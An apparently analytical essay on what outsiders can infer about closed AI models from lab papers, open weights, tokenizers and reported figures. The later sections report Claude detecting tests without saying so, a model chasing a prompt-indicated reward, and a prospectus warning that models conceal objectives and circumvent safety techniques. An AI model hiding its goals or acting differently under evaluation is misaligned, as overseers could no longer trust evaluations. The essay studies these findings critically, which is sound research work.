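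The only compute figure in the paper is for an open model. Reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on two nodes, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 36 hours on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. At a hypothetical rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $1,440. The full bill would also include the warm start, the summaries from Opus 4.5 and any failed runs.

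To turn this into an estimate for Claude, an outsider would need to know what the total depends on:

GPU-hours ≈ (steps × descriptions per step × tokens per description × compute per token) / (useful computing speed of each GPU per hour)

Compute per token grows with the number of weights the model uses for each token. The researchers mention that a description runs to about 500 tokens, but they give none of the other quantities for Claude.

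Suppose, for illustration, that a closed model uses ten times as many weights per token as Gemma. Its run would take 5,760 GPU-hours with the same number of steps on the same hardware, 1,920 with a third as many steps, and 34,560 with three times as many steps on hardware running at half the efficiency. The highest figure is 18 times the lowest, although the model's size is the same in all three cases. An outsider would have to work backwards to the size from the run's total GPU-hours, which Anthropic hasn't published.

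Outsiders can't infer the missing training details from the FVE. It rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the steps by the same factor, which may differ between models. The scores are also hard to compare across sources. The model card for the Gemma 27B verbalizer gives an FVE of 0.763 on its training data, while the paper gives 0.71. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an independent reproduction on a newer Gemma model, warns that a different choice of baseline would raise its own score by about ten percentage points.

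### Settings tuned on the proxy and settings carried over

If researchers chose a setting by trying several values on the proxy and keeping the one that worked best, outsiders can learn only about the proxy from it. The researchers would have chosen the same value whatever the closed model was like, so it is not evidence for or against any hypothesis about that model. If they carried the setting over from the closed model's run, outsiders can learn about both models from it.

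Before inserting an activation into the verbalizer, a natural language autoencoder multiplies it by a fixed number, which the researchers tuned on open proxy models. They tried a range of values and found that roughly the 75th percentile of activation sizes at the relevant layer works well. An outsider can compute that percentile for Gemma, but not for Claude without access to its activations.

The origin of a setting is often less clear. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a baseline version on Qwen3-8B. Bazzani did the work as an Anthropic fellow, and Mossing works there and co-wrote the original paper. They trained for 500 rounds of GRPO with a batch size of 256, a group size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.000005, and they read layer 24 of 36, again two-thirds of the way through the model. They present this as the recipe of Fraser-Taliente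 and colleagues, so the choice of layer is probably inherited. They give no indication that anyone used the learning rate on Claude.

The researchers say explicitly that they tuned on Qwen. They chose layer 12 for injecting artificial concepts because it gave the most coherent and effective results of the layers they tried. They also warn that some of their tests won't work on a stronger model. One test checks whether an autoencoder can reveal what a model knows about a writer but can't report when asked, such as the writer's native language. Qwen3-8B is poor at naming the language from the writer's essay alone, but Claude Opus 4.8 is much better, so an autoencoder can add less on Claude.

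Independent reproductions help show how much a reported hyperparameter reveals about a lab's methods. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder used a batch size of 522, about double Bazzani and Mossing's, and reached an FVE of about 78% after 800 steps. ceselder reports choosing the larger batch because it reduced noise and gave a better final score. Both projects used a group size of 8. If outsiders with no access to Claude also settle on 8, an 8 in an Anthropic paper is no evidence about Anthropic's internal practice.

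Researchers can also carry settings over from the open model to the closed one, so a setting used on both may reflect a quirk of the open model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply a logarithm to the verbalizer's reward. They added it after seeing some very large errors on Gemma 3 27B, which occasionally produces activations far bigger than usual. They later began rescaling all activations to the same length, which removed the original reason for the logarithm, but they kept it. They also note that Fraser-Taliente invented the technique while in Anthropic's Fellows Program, where open models are the norm.

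An outsider who suspects that a lab carried a setting over from elsewhere can test this by trying a range of values on the proxy. If the published value is close to the best one, tuning on the proxy explains it. If it is far off, the lab may have brought it from elsewhere, or may not have had time to tune it. The compute needed for such tests is falling. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to search for a good learning rate by training only some of a model's blocks (its repeated groups of layers). On a model with 6.7 billion weights, this took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of a full search over 20 candidates.

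### Which settings depend on the size of the model

If a lab did carry a setting over, what it reveals about the closed model depends on whether the right value varies with model size. The share of chat data, the position of the layer and the group size are not strongly linked to scale, so they reveal something about the lab's methods but not the size of its model. The learning rate, batch size and length of training are strongly linked to scale, and research on hyperparameter transfer describes how.

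Developers want to find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one. This fails in the standard setup because the best learning rate shifts as the model grows. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) fixes this by rescaling the learning rate for each part of the network according to its width. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple extended the idea in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025). They tuned settings on a model with 50 million weights and transferred them, without further tuning, to a run with about 600 times as much compute.

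Leaving depth aside, their rule for most of a network's weights is

new rate / old rate = (1 / m_N) × √(m_B / m_D)

where m_N is how many times wider the new model is, m_B how many times larger its batches are, and m_D how many times more data it trains on.

An outsider trying to infer a closed model's width from its learning rate would also need to know the batch size and the amount of training data. In an invented example, the best learning rate on a proxy of width 4,096 is 0.000004, and a lab reveals that its closed run used 0.000001. If the batch size and the amount of data were the same, the closed model would be four times as wide, at 16,384. If its batches were four times as large, the width would be 32,768. If instead it trained on four times as much data, the width would be 8,192. At a fixed depth, the number of weights grows with the square of the width, so the largest of these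 models would have 16 times as many weights as the smallest.

The batch size is no easier to interpret. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) keeps the learning rate constant under μP and increases the batch size with the square root of the width. Under that rule, a doubled batch size would imply a model four times as wide. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that labs also choose batch sizes to suit their available memory and chips, which can change from week to week.

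μP itself also weakens the clue. A lab that uses it can write down one base learning rate for models of every width and let its code do the rescaling. If it publishes the base rate, the number is the same whether the closed model is narrow or wide. Transfer methods therefore make it more likely that a lab uses the same setting on a proxy and on its closed model, while making that setting less informative about size.

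These rules come mostly from models that researchers trained from scratch, whereas safety papers usually report fine-tuning, where the patterns are less settled. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* found that the best learning rate falls as researchers train more of the model's blocks, at a speed that depends on the numerical precision of the weight updates. With four times as many trainable blocks, the best rate drops to about a quarter at 32-bit precision and to about a half with direct 16-bit updates, so an outsider who assumed the wrong precision would be off by a factor of about two.

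The best learning rate can also rise with model size. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and which Sheshadri and colleagues used for their Llama auditing target. The best rate rose from 0.000002 on a Llama model with 1 billion weights to 0.000004 on one with 3 billion, so anyone who assumed that a lower rate meant a larger model would have put the two in the wrong order. The best rate also depended on which set of tests the researchers wanted to do well on.

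### Guessing the width of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024

Readers had already tried to relate published settings to a closed model's dimensions two years earlier, when Anthropic ran its interpretability experiments directly on Claude. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of "features" from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers reported that their three dictionaries had exactly 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. They withheld the model's size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer, explaining that Claude was proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons.

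Interpretability researchers wanted to know the ratio of these dictionaries' size to the model's width, a standard way to describe a sparse autoencoder. Aizi (2024) tried to estimate it in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. If Sonnet had the same architecture as GPT-3, its width would be about 12,000, and the dictionaries would be 83, 333 and 2,833 times as large as that.

Aizi acknowledged that Sonnet's width wasn't public and gave a more cautious bound in a footnote. The prediction market estimate for the larger Claude 3 Opus was roughly one to two trillion weights, so he assumed Sonnet had at most one trillion. A model built like GPT-3 has about 12 × layers × width² weights. With 96 layers and a width of 30,000, the total is 1.04 trillion, so he was reasonably confident that the width was at most 30,000 and the smallest ratio at least 33. The bound depends heavily on the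 assumed depth. With 48 layers, the width could be nearly 42,000 for a trillion weights.

Other readers assumed different sizes. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* guessed that Sonnet was closer in size to Llama 70B, which would make its width about 8,200. In a summary for policymakers, Ryzhenkov and Volkov of Palisade Research described Anthropic's paper as extending interpretability to "7B (GPT-3.5-class)" models. The assumed sizes therefore ranged from 7 billion weights to a cap of one trillion.

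All of them assumed a width and used it to calculate the ratio, rather than inferring the width from the dictionaries. They couldn't have learned much from the sizes, because all three are powers of two (2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵), which are common choices in computing whatever the model. Anthropic's earlier work had mostly used dictionaries eight times as large as the input. If Templeton and colleagues had kept to that convention and reported a dictionary of 98,304 features, anyone could have divided by eight to get a width of 12,288.

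Leaving out the units may also have kept readers from working out the width. A sparse autoencoder has roughly 2 × width × features weights, and the compute needed to train it grows with the number of weights times the amount of data. A reader who knew the compute, the number of features and the amount of data could solve for the width. The paper's scaling plots relate compute to the number of features and training steps, so units on the compute axis would have given readers much of what they needed. Templeton and colleagues' May 2026 version still leaves out Sonnet's size, so readers can't yet tell which of the 2024 guesses came closest.

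## What do a lab's remarks about its own models reveal?

When a lab releases an open model, it usually explains where the idea came from, often by describing a closed system. Such remarks are easier to interpret than a learning rate because the lab states which system it means. But they are only a few sentences long, outsiders can't rerun the work behind them, and the lab decides which ones to make.

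### The open classifier and the internal tool

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights that classify text into categories a user defines, such as safe and unsafe. OpenAI made them by further training its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with ordinary safety classifiers, which learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a written policy. These classifiers never receive the policy itself, so changing it requires retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard takes both the policy and the text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and reword it later without retraining the model.

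OpenAI describes the release as an open-weight implementation of an approach it developed internally, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained that tool by reinforcement fine-tuning, rewarding it for labelling content as human experts would. In some areas, small, fast classifiers examine content first and pass the relevant part to Safety Reasoner. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

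OpenAI disclosed all of this deliberately and in fairly general terms. It doesn't state how many labels it used, how large Safety Reasoner is, or what share of content reaches the model. A competent rival could have guessed the training method and the use of low-compute classifiers, since both are natural choices for this job. But the announcement confirms that the approach works well enough for OpenAI to use in products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora 2.

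The remark about launch policies is more useful to outside testers. If OpenAI starts strict and relaxes later, tests run in a product's first weeks may overstate how much the product will block after a few months.

OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It says this about the open models and doesn't apply it to its own systems, so an outsider could only infer that OpenAI keeps such classifiers wherever it has enough labels.

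### What the 16% figure means

If safety reasoning takes 16 of every 100 units of compute, everything else takes 84. OpenAI was therefore using about 19 units on safety reasoning for every 100 on everything else (16/84 ≈ 0.19).

OpenAI wrote that the share "has ranged as high as 16%" in "some of our recent launches". This figure is a maximum, and OpenAI did not name the launches or give a typical value. If five launches had shares of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 16%, the statement would be true, but the average would be 6% and the median 4%.

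OpenAI also doesn't define "total compute". The term most naturally means the compute used to run the new product, because safety reasoning happens while people use it, but it could also include training. In a hypothetical case, a product uses 300 units of compute for training, then 84 for answering users and 16 for safety reasoning in its first month. Safety reasoning is then 16% of the compute used to run the product, but only 4% of the total including training. To reach 16% of that larger total, safety reasoning would have to use about 73 units, nearly as much as answering users.

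An outsider also can't work out the size of Safety Reasoner from the figure. Suppose answering 100 requests takes 84 units of compute, or 0.84 each, and safety reasoning takes 16. If Safety Reasoner reviews every request, each review takes 0.16 units, about a fifth as much as an answer. If the small classifiers send it only 20 requests, each review takes 0.80 units, almost as much as an answer. The first result would suggest a small model, and the second would suggest a large one or one that reasons at length.

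OpenAI published a maximum rather than a typical value, so the share for a typical launch is probably lower than 16%. If it were close to 16%, giving the typical value would have been more impressive. But OpenAI may have chosen the maximum because the share varies so much between launches that an average would mean little, or because it thought an average would be more useful to rivals.

OpenAI published a similar-looking figure the following summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a model) being monitored. This estimate covers watching the company's own models as they use tools, mainly in training and evaluation, and it varies substantially between workloads. The earlier figure is a peak for checking content at product launches, so the two figures don't show that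 OpenAI has devoted a steady fifth of its compute to safety since 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't give the share of its total compute that it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of its inference, the monitoring would add only 2% to the inference total.

### Safety Reasoner's scores beside the open models

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes Safety Reasoner in its comparisons. Two of the tests use public data: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, which consists of messages to an open-source chatbot. The scores are F1 scores:

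F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of flagged items that deserved a flag, and R is recall, the share of items deserving a flag that the model caught. In the third test, which is internal, the model receives several policies at once and gets credit only if its labels are right under all of them.

| Model | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) | Internal test (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
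| Safety Reasoner (closed) | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking (closed) | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |

On the 2022 set, the difference between Safety Reasoner and the open classifiers is not statistically significant, and on ToxicChat OpenAI calls Safety Reasoner's advantage marginal. Rivals can run both tests on their own classifiers to see roughly how they compare with OpenAI's internal tool. They can also download a model that does about as well on these tests.

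Equal scores don't mean that two classifiers make the same mistakes. Two that are each right on 90 of 100 items might miss the same 10 or a completely different 10. F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a classifier makes. A score of 82.8% could come from precision and recall of 82.8% each, or from precision of 75% and recall of about 92%. Someone looking for harmful content that Safety Reasoner misses would learn very little from these numbers.

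The internal test is more revealing, because Safety Reasoner leads the larger open classifier by 5.9 points. Specialised training added 13.8 points to the 120b model and 11.5 to the 20b model. After training, the 120b model beat the 20b model, which has about a sixth as many weights, by only 2.7 points. If every sixfold increase in size added another 2.7 points, size alone would explain Safety Reasoner's lead only if it had about 6 trillion weights. Two models are far too few to show a trend, but better training data or a better starting model seems a more likely explanation. The test also uses OpenAI's own labels, and Safety Reasoner may have had more training on similar labels.

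OpenAI's wording also hints at model size. It calls it surprising that the open classifiers beat gpt-5-thinking on the internal test despite their "small size", which implies that gpt-5-thinking is larger, as most readers would have assumed. OpenAI also says that gpt-5-thinking and Safety Reasoner slightly outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat, but that gpt-oss-safeguard's relatively small size should still make it preferable for this type of task. If OpenAI meant preferable to both, then Safety Reasoner is also larger than the open classifiers, but the remark may refer only to gpt-5-thinking and reveal nothing about Safety Reasoner. Any hint about Safety Reasoner's size is leakage, because OpenAI did not set out to describe it.

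### Signs that Claude recognises a test

Anthropic has publicly described how one of its closed models behaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into English, to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic reported these signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had let the company train on their data. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though Claude never said it suspected a test.

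To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and generated a description of the activation at each. They counted a transcript as test-aware if an automated grader found test awareness in even one description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

They warn that the measure is not calibrated. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and they call the one-in-50 rule arbitrary. A simple calculation shows how much the rule matters. If each description independently has a chance p of mentioning a test, the chance of flagging a transcript is

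1 − (1 − p)^50

A result of 26% corresponds to a chance of about 0.6% per sampled token that the transcript is flagged. At that rate, sampling 10 tokens would flag about 6% of transcripts, and sampling 200 would flag 70%. These numbers are only illustrative, because descriptions from the same transcript aren't really independent.

The difference between tests and real use is more trustworthy than either percentage, because the researchers applied the same rule to both. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed level, as it should if it tracks suspicion. They also checked 50 transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool. The measure flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with only two cases in 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere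 from about 0.5% to 14%. The 16% and 26% results are above that range, while a test with a 6% result might not differ from ordinary use.

On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned being tested. Anthropic had used a different activation-reading tool on the same test for its earlier Opus 4.6 system card, a long report on the model's safety and abilities. It also sampled 50 tokens, counted any sign of awareness, and found "very high rates" of unspoken awareness. The choice of tool can therefore greatly change how much unspoken awareness a lab detects.

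Another experiment in the system card gives outsiders limited support for concluding that Claude behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with being tested, some misbehaviour in automated audits rose modestly, mostly cooperation with harmful requests, but blackmail stayed near zero.

The descriptions sometimes include the name SWE-bench, which is weak evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on the benchmark's answers. People discuss the benchmark widely online, so a model could learn to recognise its format without seeing a solution. The verbalizer that writes the descriptions is also a copy of Claude and might have supplied the name itself.

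### Faults in Claude's training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In the system card, Anthropic reported that the model represented the other language internally long before writing in it, but did not identify a cause in the training data. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported one. They suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for supervised fine-tuning and mistakenly left the replies in the original language, and they later found training data that matched.

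Anthropic disclosed the fault deliberately, but outsiders can also infer from it that some prompts in Claude's fine-tuning data had been translated and that the company's checks missed some faulty pairs. They can't tell how many pairs were faulty, or whether Anthropic translated the prompts itself or acquired them already translated. A rival's most practical response would be to search its own data for the same mistake.

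The system card also describes a geometry problem in which Claude repeatedly worked out the right answer, 24, but then wrote 48. The stored answer was wrong, so training had rewarded 48. An outsider can infer that Anthropic rewards Claude for matching stored answers on at least some mathematics problems, and that some of those answers are wrong. Rewarding such matches is common practice in the industry, and anyone who has built a large dataset would expect some errors.

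These accounts of mistakes are more specific than Anthropic's formal description of the data. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, objects that the card describes training data only by broad category and gives no information about compute.

Anthropic's announcement states these claims more strongly than the paper does. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the autoencoders helped researchers "discover training data that caused" the language switching. In the paper, the researchers wrote only that the data they found "corroborated" their hypothesis. They don't report retraining the model without that data, which would have tested the cause directly. The announcement also gives the 26% figure without the warning about calibration, though it includes a caution that the descriptions can be wrong. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach similarly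 criticizes the announcement for skipping three structural problems that the researchers acknowledge in the paper. Where the two differ, the paper is the better guide to what the researchers established.

A qualification can greatly weaken a lab's claim about its own model. In a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 in a measure of how often the model mentions being tested, but warns that other internal and external analysis confounds the result. The lower rate may therefore not mean that the tests had become more trustworthy, because the model may recognise tests as often as before and mention them less.

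### Why labs volunteer these remarks

A lab that wants to look careful has a reason to publish a figure like 16% whether it is typical or exceptional. The remark is therefore good evidence that safety reasoning reached that level at least once, but readers can infer little from it about the share OpenAI usually devotes to safety reasoning.

The language-switching story helped Anthropic, although admitting a fault may seem more credible because it makes the lab look worse. The story showed that a new tool could trace a strange behaviour to its source, and the fault affected only early versions of the model. A remark in the paper's appendix did less to promote the lab. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for an odd one, after a prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that this result appears not to replicate on the public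 interface to Claude. This admission is more convincing as candour because it weakens their own example. It also suggests that they ran Claude with different settings from those available to customers.

Labs have different incentives when they write for investors. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports the company's warning that Claude models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic added that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline as a result". Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, which encourages them to include even unlikely risks. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company plays down both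 the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. Investors may see a large share of compute spent on safety as an expense, even though it may reassure a regulator.

Looking careful can also hurt a lab politically. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's concern that its position on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action". Readers can't assume, then, that emphasising safety always benefits a lab. A remark is more persuasive when the lab had reason to withhold it from its intended audience.

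Legal risk discourages labs from lying outright. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, in an investigation into possible harm to consumers. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), Curi's source said that the demands also covered marketing materials. A lab that invented a figure would risk exposure if investigators compared it with internal records. That comparison would do less to expose a selective figure, since a reported maximum can be accurate however low the other values are.

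## Can the open model itself expose facts about the closed one?

A lab that builds its own open model usually reuses parts of its closed ones, such as the tokenizer, the filters for training data or the training methods. Anyone who downloads the open model can then examine some of those parts directly. Llama and Qwen don't expose parts of Claude this way, because Anthropic built neither of them.

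The clearest example is gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 and later turned into gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Tokenizers and embeddings

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and replaces each piece of text with the number of the matching token. Developers often build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. Common words become single tokens, while rarer ones are split, as when OpenAI's tokenizer cuts "indivisible" into "indiv" and "isible". A long phrase becomes a single token only if it was very common in the sample, so the vocabulary is a rough record of that text.

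The model looks up each token in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per token. Training adjusts the rows until tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar rows. In gpt-oss the table has 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers, or about 579 million weights. A second table, the unembedding matrix, turns the model's final activation into a score for every possible next token.

If a token is in the vocabulary but rare in the training text, its row in the embedding matrix may carry little meaning and the model may handle it strangely. Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens. When someone asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

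### What OpenAI states about the shared parts

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the open models' tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, adding tokens that mark the structure of a chat. OpenAI also reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from the pretraining text. It post-trained the models with reinforcement-learning techniques similar to those for its reasoning model o3, and says their personality resembles ChatGPT's as a result. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) instead compares the post-training to o4-mini's, which included supervised fine-tuning and a "high-compute" reinforcement-learning stage.

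These are all disclosures, though "similar" is vague. Since one document names o3 and the other o4-mini, OpenAI probably means a family of methods used for both. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* adds in its abstract that training involved "large-scale distillation" but doesn't name the teacher. A closed OpenAI model is the obvious candidate, though the company doesn't confirm it.

Outsiders might learn more from the weights than from these statements. To find out what GPT-4o's filters remove, they could look for gaps in gpt-oss's knowledge of hazardous biology. The gaps would be hard to interpret, because gpt-oss was also trained to refuse questions on the subject, and small models fail to learn or retain many facts that no filter removed. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, but it can't show why a fact is missing.

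### What the vocabulary reveals without any weights

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so outsiders could study the vocabulary of its closed models before gpt-oss existed. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss. Experts labelled 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted, mostly phrases from online gambling (459) and pornography (219). GPT-4's older vocabulary had none.

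The closed models often fail to explain or repeat these tokens correctly. GPT-4o correctly explained 44% of the polluted Chinese tokens, compared with 88% of normal ones, and repeated 54%, compared with 96%. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses the older vocabulary and therefore receives the same phrases in smaller pieces, repeated all of them correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how common the phrases were. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent pairs first, so a low token number suggests a common phrase. They fitted the relationship between token number and frequency on public datasets, then applied it to GPT-4o's vocabulary. They estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese pretraining data, based on her name. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this figure. It also depends on OpenAI having built the vocabulary from the same mix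 of text it later used to train the model.

### What the gpt-oss embeddings added

In September 2025, an independent researcher used gpt-oss's open weights to look for unusual tokens without reading through the whole vocabulary. The researcher measured the length of each token's row in the embedding matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and looked at the longest and shortest rows. About 936 rows had a length of around 2. Nearly all of them belonged to reserved tokens and to bytes that ordinary text doesn't contain, so these tokens had probably never appeared in training.

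Some of the longest rows, at 212 to 247, belonged to English words common in code and reasoning, such as "accordingly" and "code". Among tokens with non-English characters, Chinese gambling and pornography phrases had some of the longest rows, at around 195 to 212. This was surprising, because tokens the model had never seen should have been in the short group.

The researcher then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and both gpt-oss models to translate each one and name its language. Each model got four attempts per token. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, answered correctly every time, so the phrases were translatable. A model can hardly translate a single token whose row was never trained, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared somewhere in training.

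In the published results, GPT-5 translated 18 tokens correctly on all four attempts and failed every time on 19. The larger gpt-oss model got a perfect score on only 10, eight of which were among GPT-5's 18. An outsider who had tested only the open model would have missed more than half of the tokens that GPT-5 reliably translated. The open weights were useful for choosing which tokens to test, but the evidence about GPT-5 came from testing GPT-5 itself.

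Four attempts are also very few, so a model that fails all four could still have a true success rate as high as about 50%. One lottery phrase appears in two rows of the results, and GPT-5 translated it correctly two or three times in one of those rows and never in the other.

### Objections to the embedding analysis

The researcher suggested that the short rows could reveal how many training steps OpenAI took. The idea relies on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If a token never appears in the text, weight decay is the only thing that changes its row, so after t steps

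final length = starting length × (1 − ηλ)^t

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. As an invented example, suppose ηλ is 0.00003. A row that shrank from 50 to 2 would imply about 107,000 steps, and one that shrank from 20 to 2 would imply about 77,000. Outsiders don't know the starting length, the learning rate or the strength of the decay.

They also don't know whether OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings. Critics of the analysis pointed out that developers commonly exempt them. If OpenAI did so, the unused rows may have started at a length of about 2 and stayed there, and their length would not indicate the number of steps. Both explanations support the conclusion that the tokens were unused. Even a reliable step count would describe gpt-oss's training run rather than GPT-5's.

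Another critic asked whether gpt-oss uses one table for both embedding and unembedding, which would matter because training can change an unembedding row even when its token never appears. OpenAI's model card lists 1.16 billion weights for the two together, which matches two tables of 579 million each, so the tables are separate. With separate tables, training changes an embedding row only when its token appears in the text, apart from any weight decay. The long embedding rows for the gambling phrases therefore suggest that those phrases appeared in gpt-oss's training text, unless the rows started out long.

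A row's length still has too many possible causes to measure how often a token appeared. The researcher offered two explanations for the long rows of coding words. Reinforcement learning on code may have come last, while the other rows slowly shrank, or training may give unusually large updates to words that matter for reasoning. An outsider can't tell from the finished table which explanation is right.

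The headline conclusion was that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. The test can't show that OpenAI trained on the websites themselves, though many readers took it that way. The phrases also appear in moderators' blocklists, some of them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and in spam inserted into unrelated pages. In one public dataset, Zhang and colleagues found an ordinary Chinese news page whose top and bottom contained the same gambling phrase 67 times.

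To test whether GitHub was the source, the researcher compared each phrase's number of GitHub search hits with the number of correct answers from the GPT models. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.448, a moderate association. But the researcher acknowledged that a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too.

Failed translations are harder to interpret than successful ones. The researcher took a failure to mean that the token was probably absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the phrases were common in pretraining, usually next to other spam, but absent from later training, so the model learned which tokens appear together without learning what they mean. The long rows in gpt-oss fit their explanation better.

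The glitch tokens still show that GPT-5 and gpt-oss both saw at least some of these phrases, and that OpenAI cleaned the Chinese text imperfectly. That might embarrass the company, but it would hardly help a rival build a better model. Glitch tokens may be more useful for identifying an unnamed model behind someone else's product, since a model that mishandles these phrases probably uses OpenAI's vocabulary.

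### Recovering post-training data from open weights

Post-training data would be much more valuable to a rival. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) showed that open models can reproduce it. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn, it often generated a question and answer very close to one in its post-training set.

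Their main test used OLMo 2, whose developer publishes all the training data. They compared the generated samples with the real ones by meaning, because matching by spelling missed at least nine in ten of the recited examples. To do this, they used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers. They then trained a fresh 7-billion-weight model on about 930,000 recovered samples. It performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data, but scored about 50% on an instruction-following test, compared with the other model's 66%. A model trained by reinforcement learning also recited some of its training questions word for word.

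The method requires control over the markers. Anyone running gpt-oss has that control, but users of closed models ordinarily don't. If OpenAI used some of the same problems to train gpt-oss and o4-mini, an outsider could recover part of o4-mini's training data from the open model. Distillation could have a similar effect, because a teacher model that recites its training data passes some of it on to the student. But an outsider who extracted a mathematics problem from gpt-oss couldn't tell whether o4-mini had trained on it. Barbero and colleagues could confirm their matches only because they had the original data.

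### Testing for a common ancestor

Outsiders might also want to know whether an open and a closed model were trained from the same pretrained model. If gpt-oss and o4-mini were, o4-mini would probably share the published dimensions of gpt-oss, such as its 36 layers and 117 billion weights.

Subliminal learning offers a possible test. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named the owl its favourite animal more often. The effect seemed to require a teacher and student built on the same base model.

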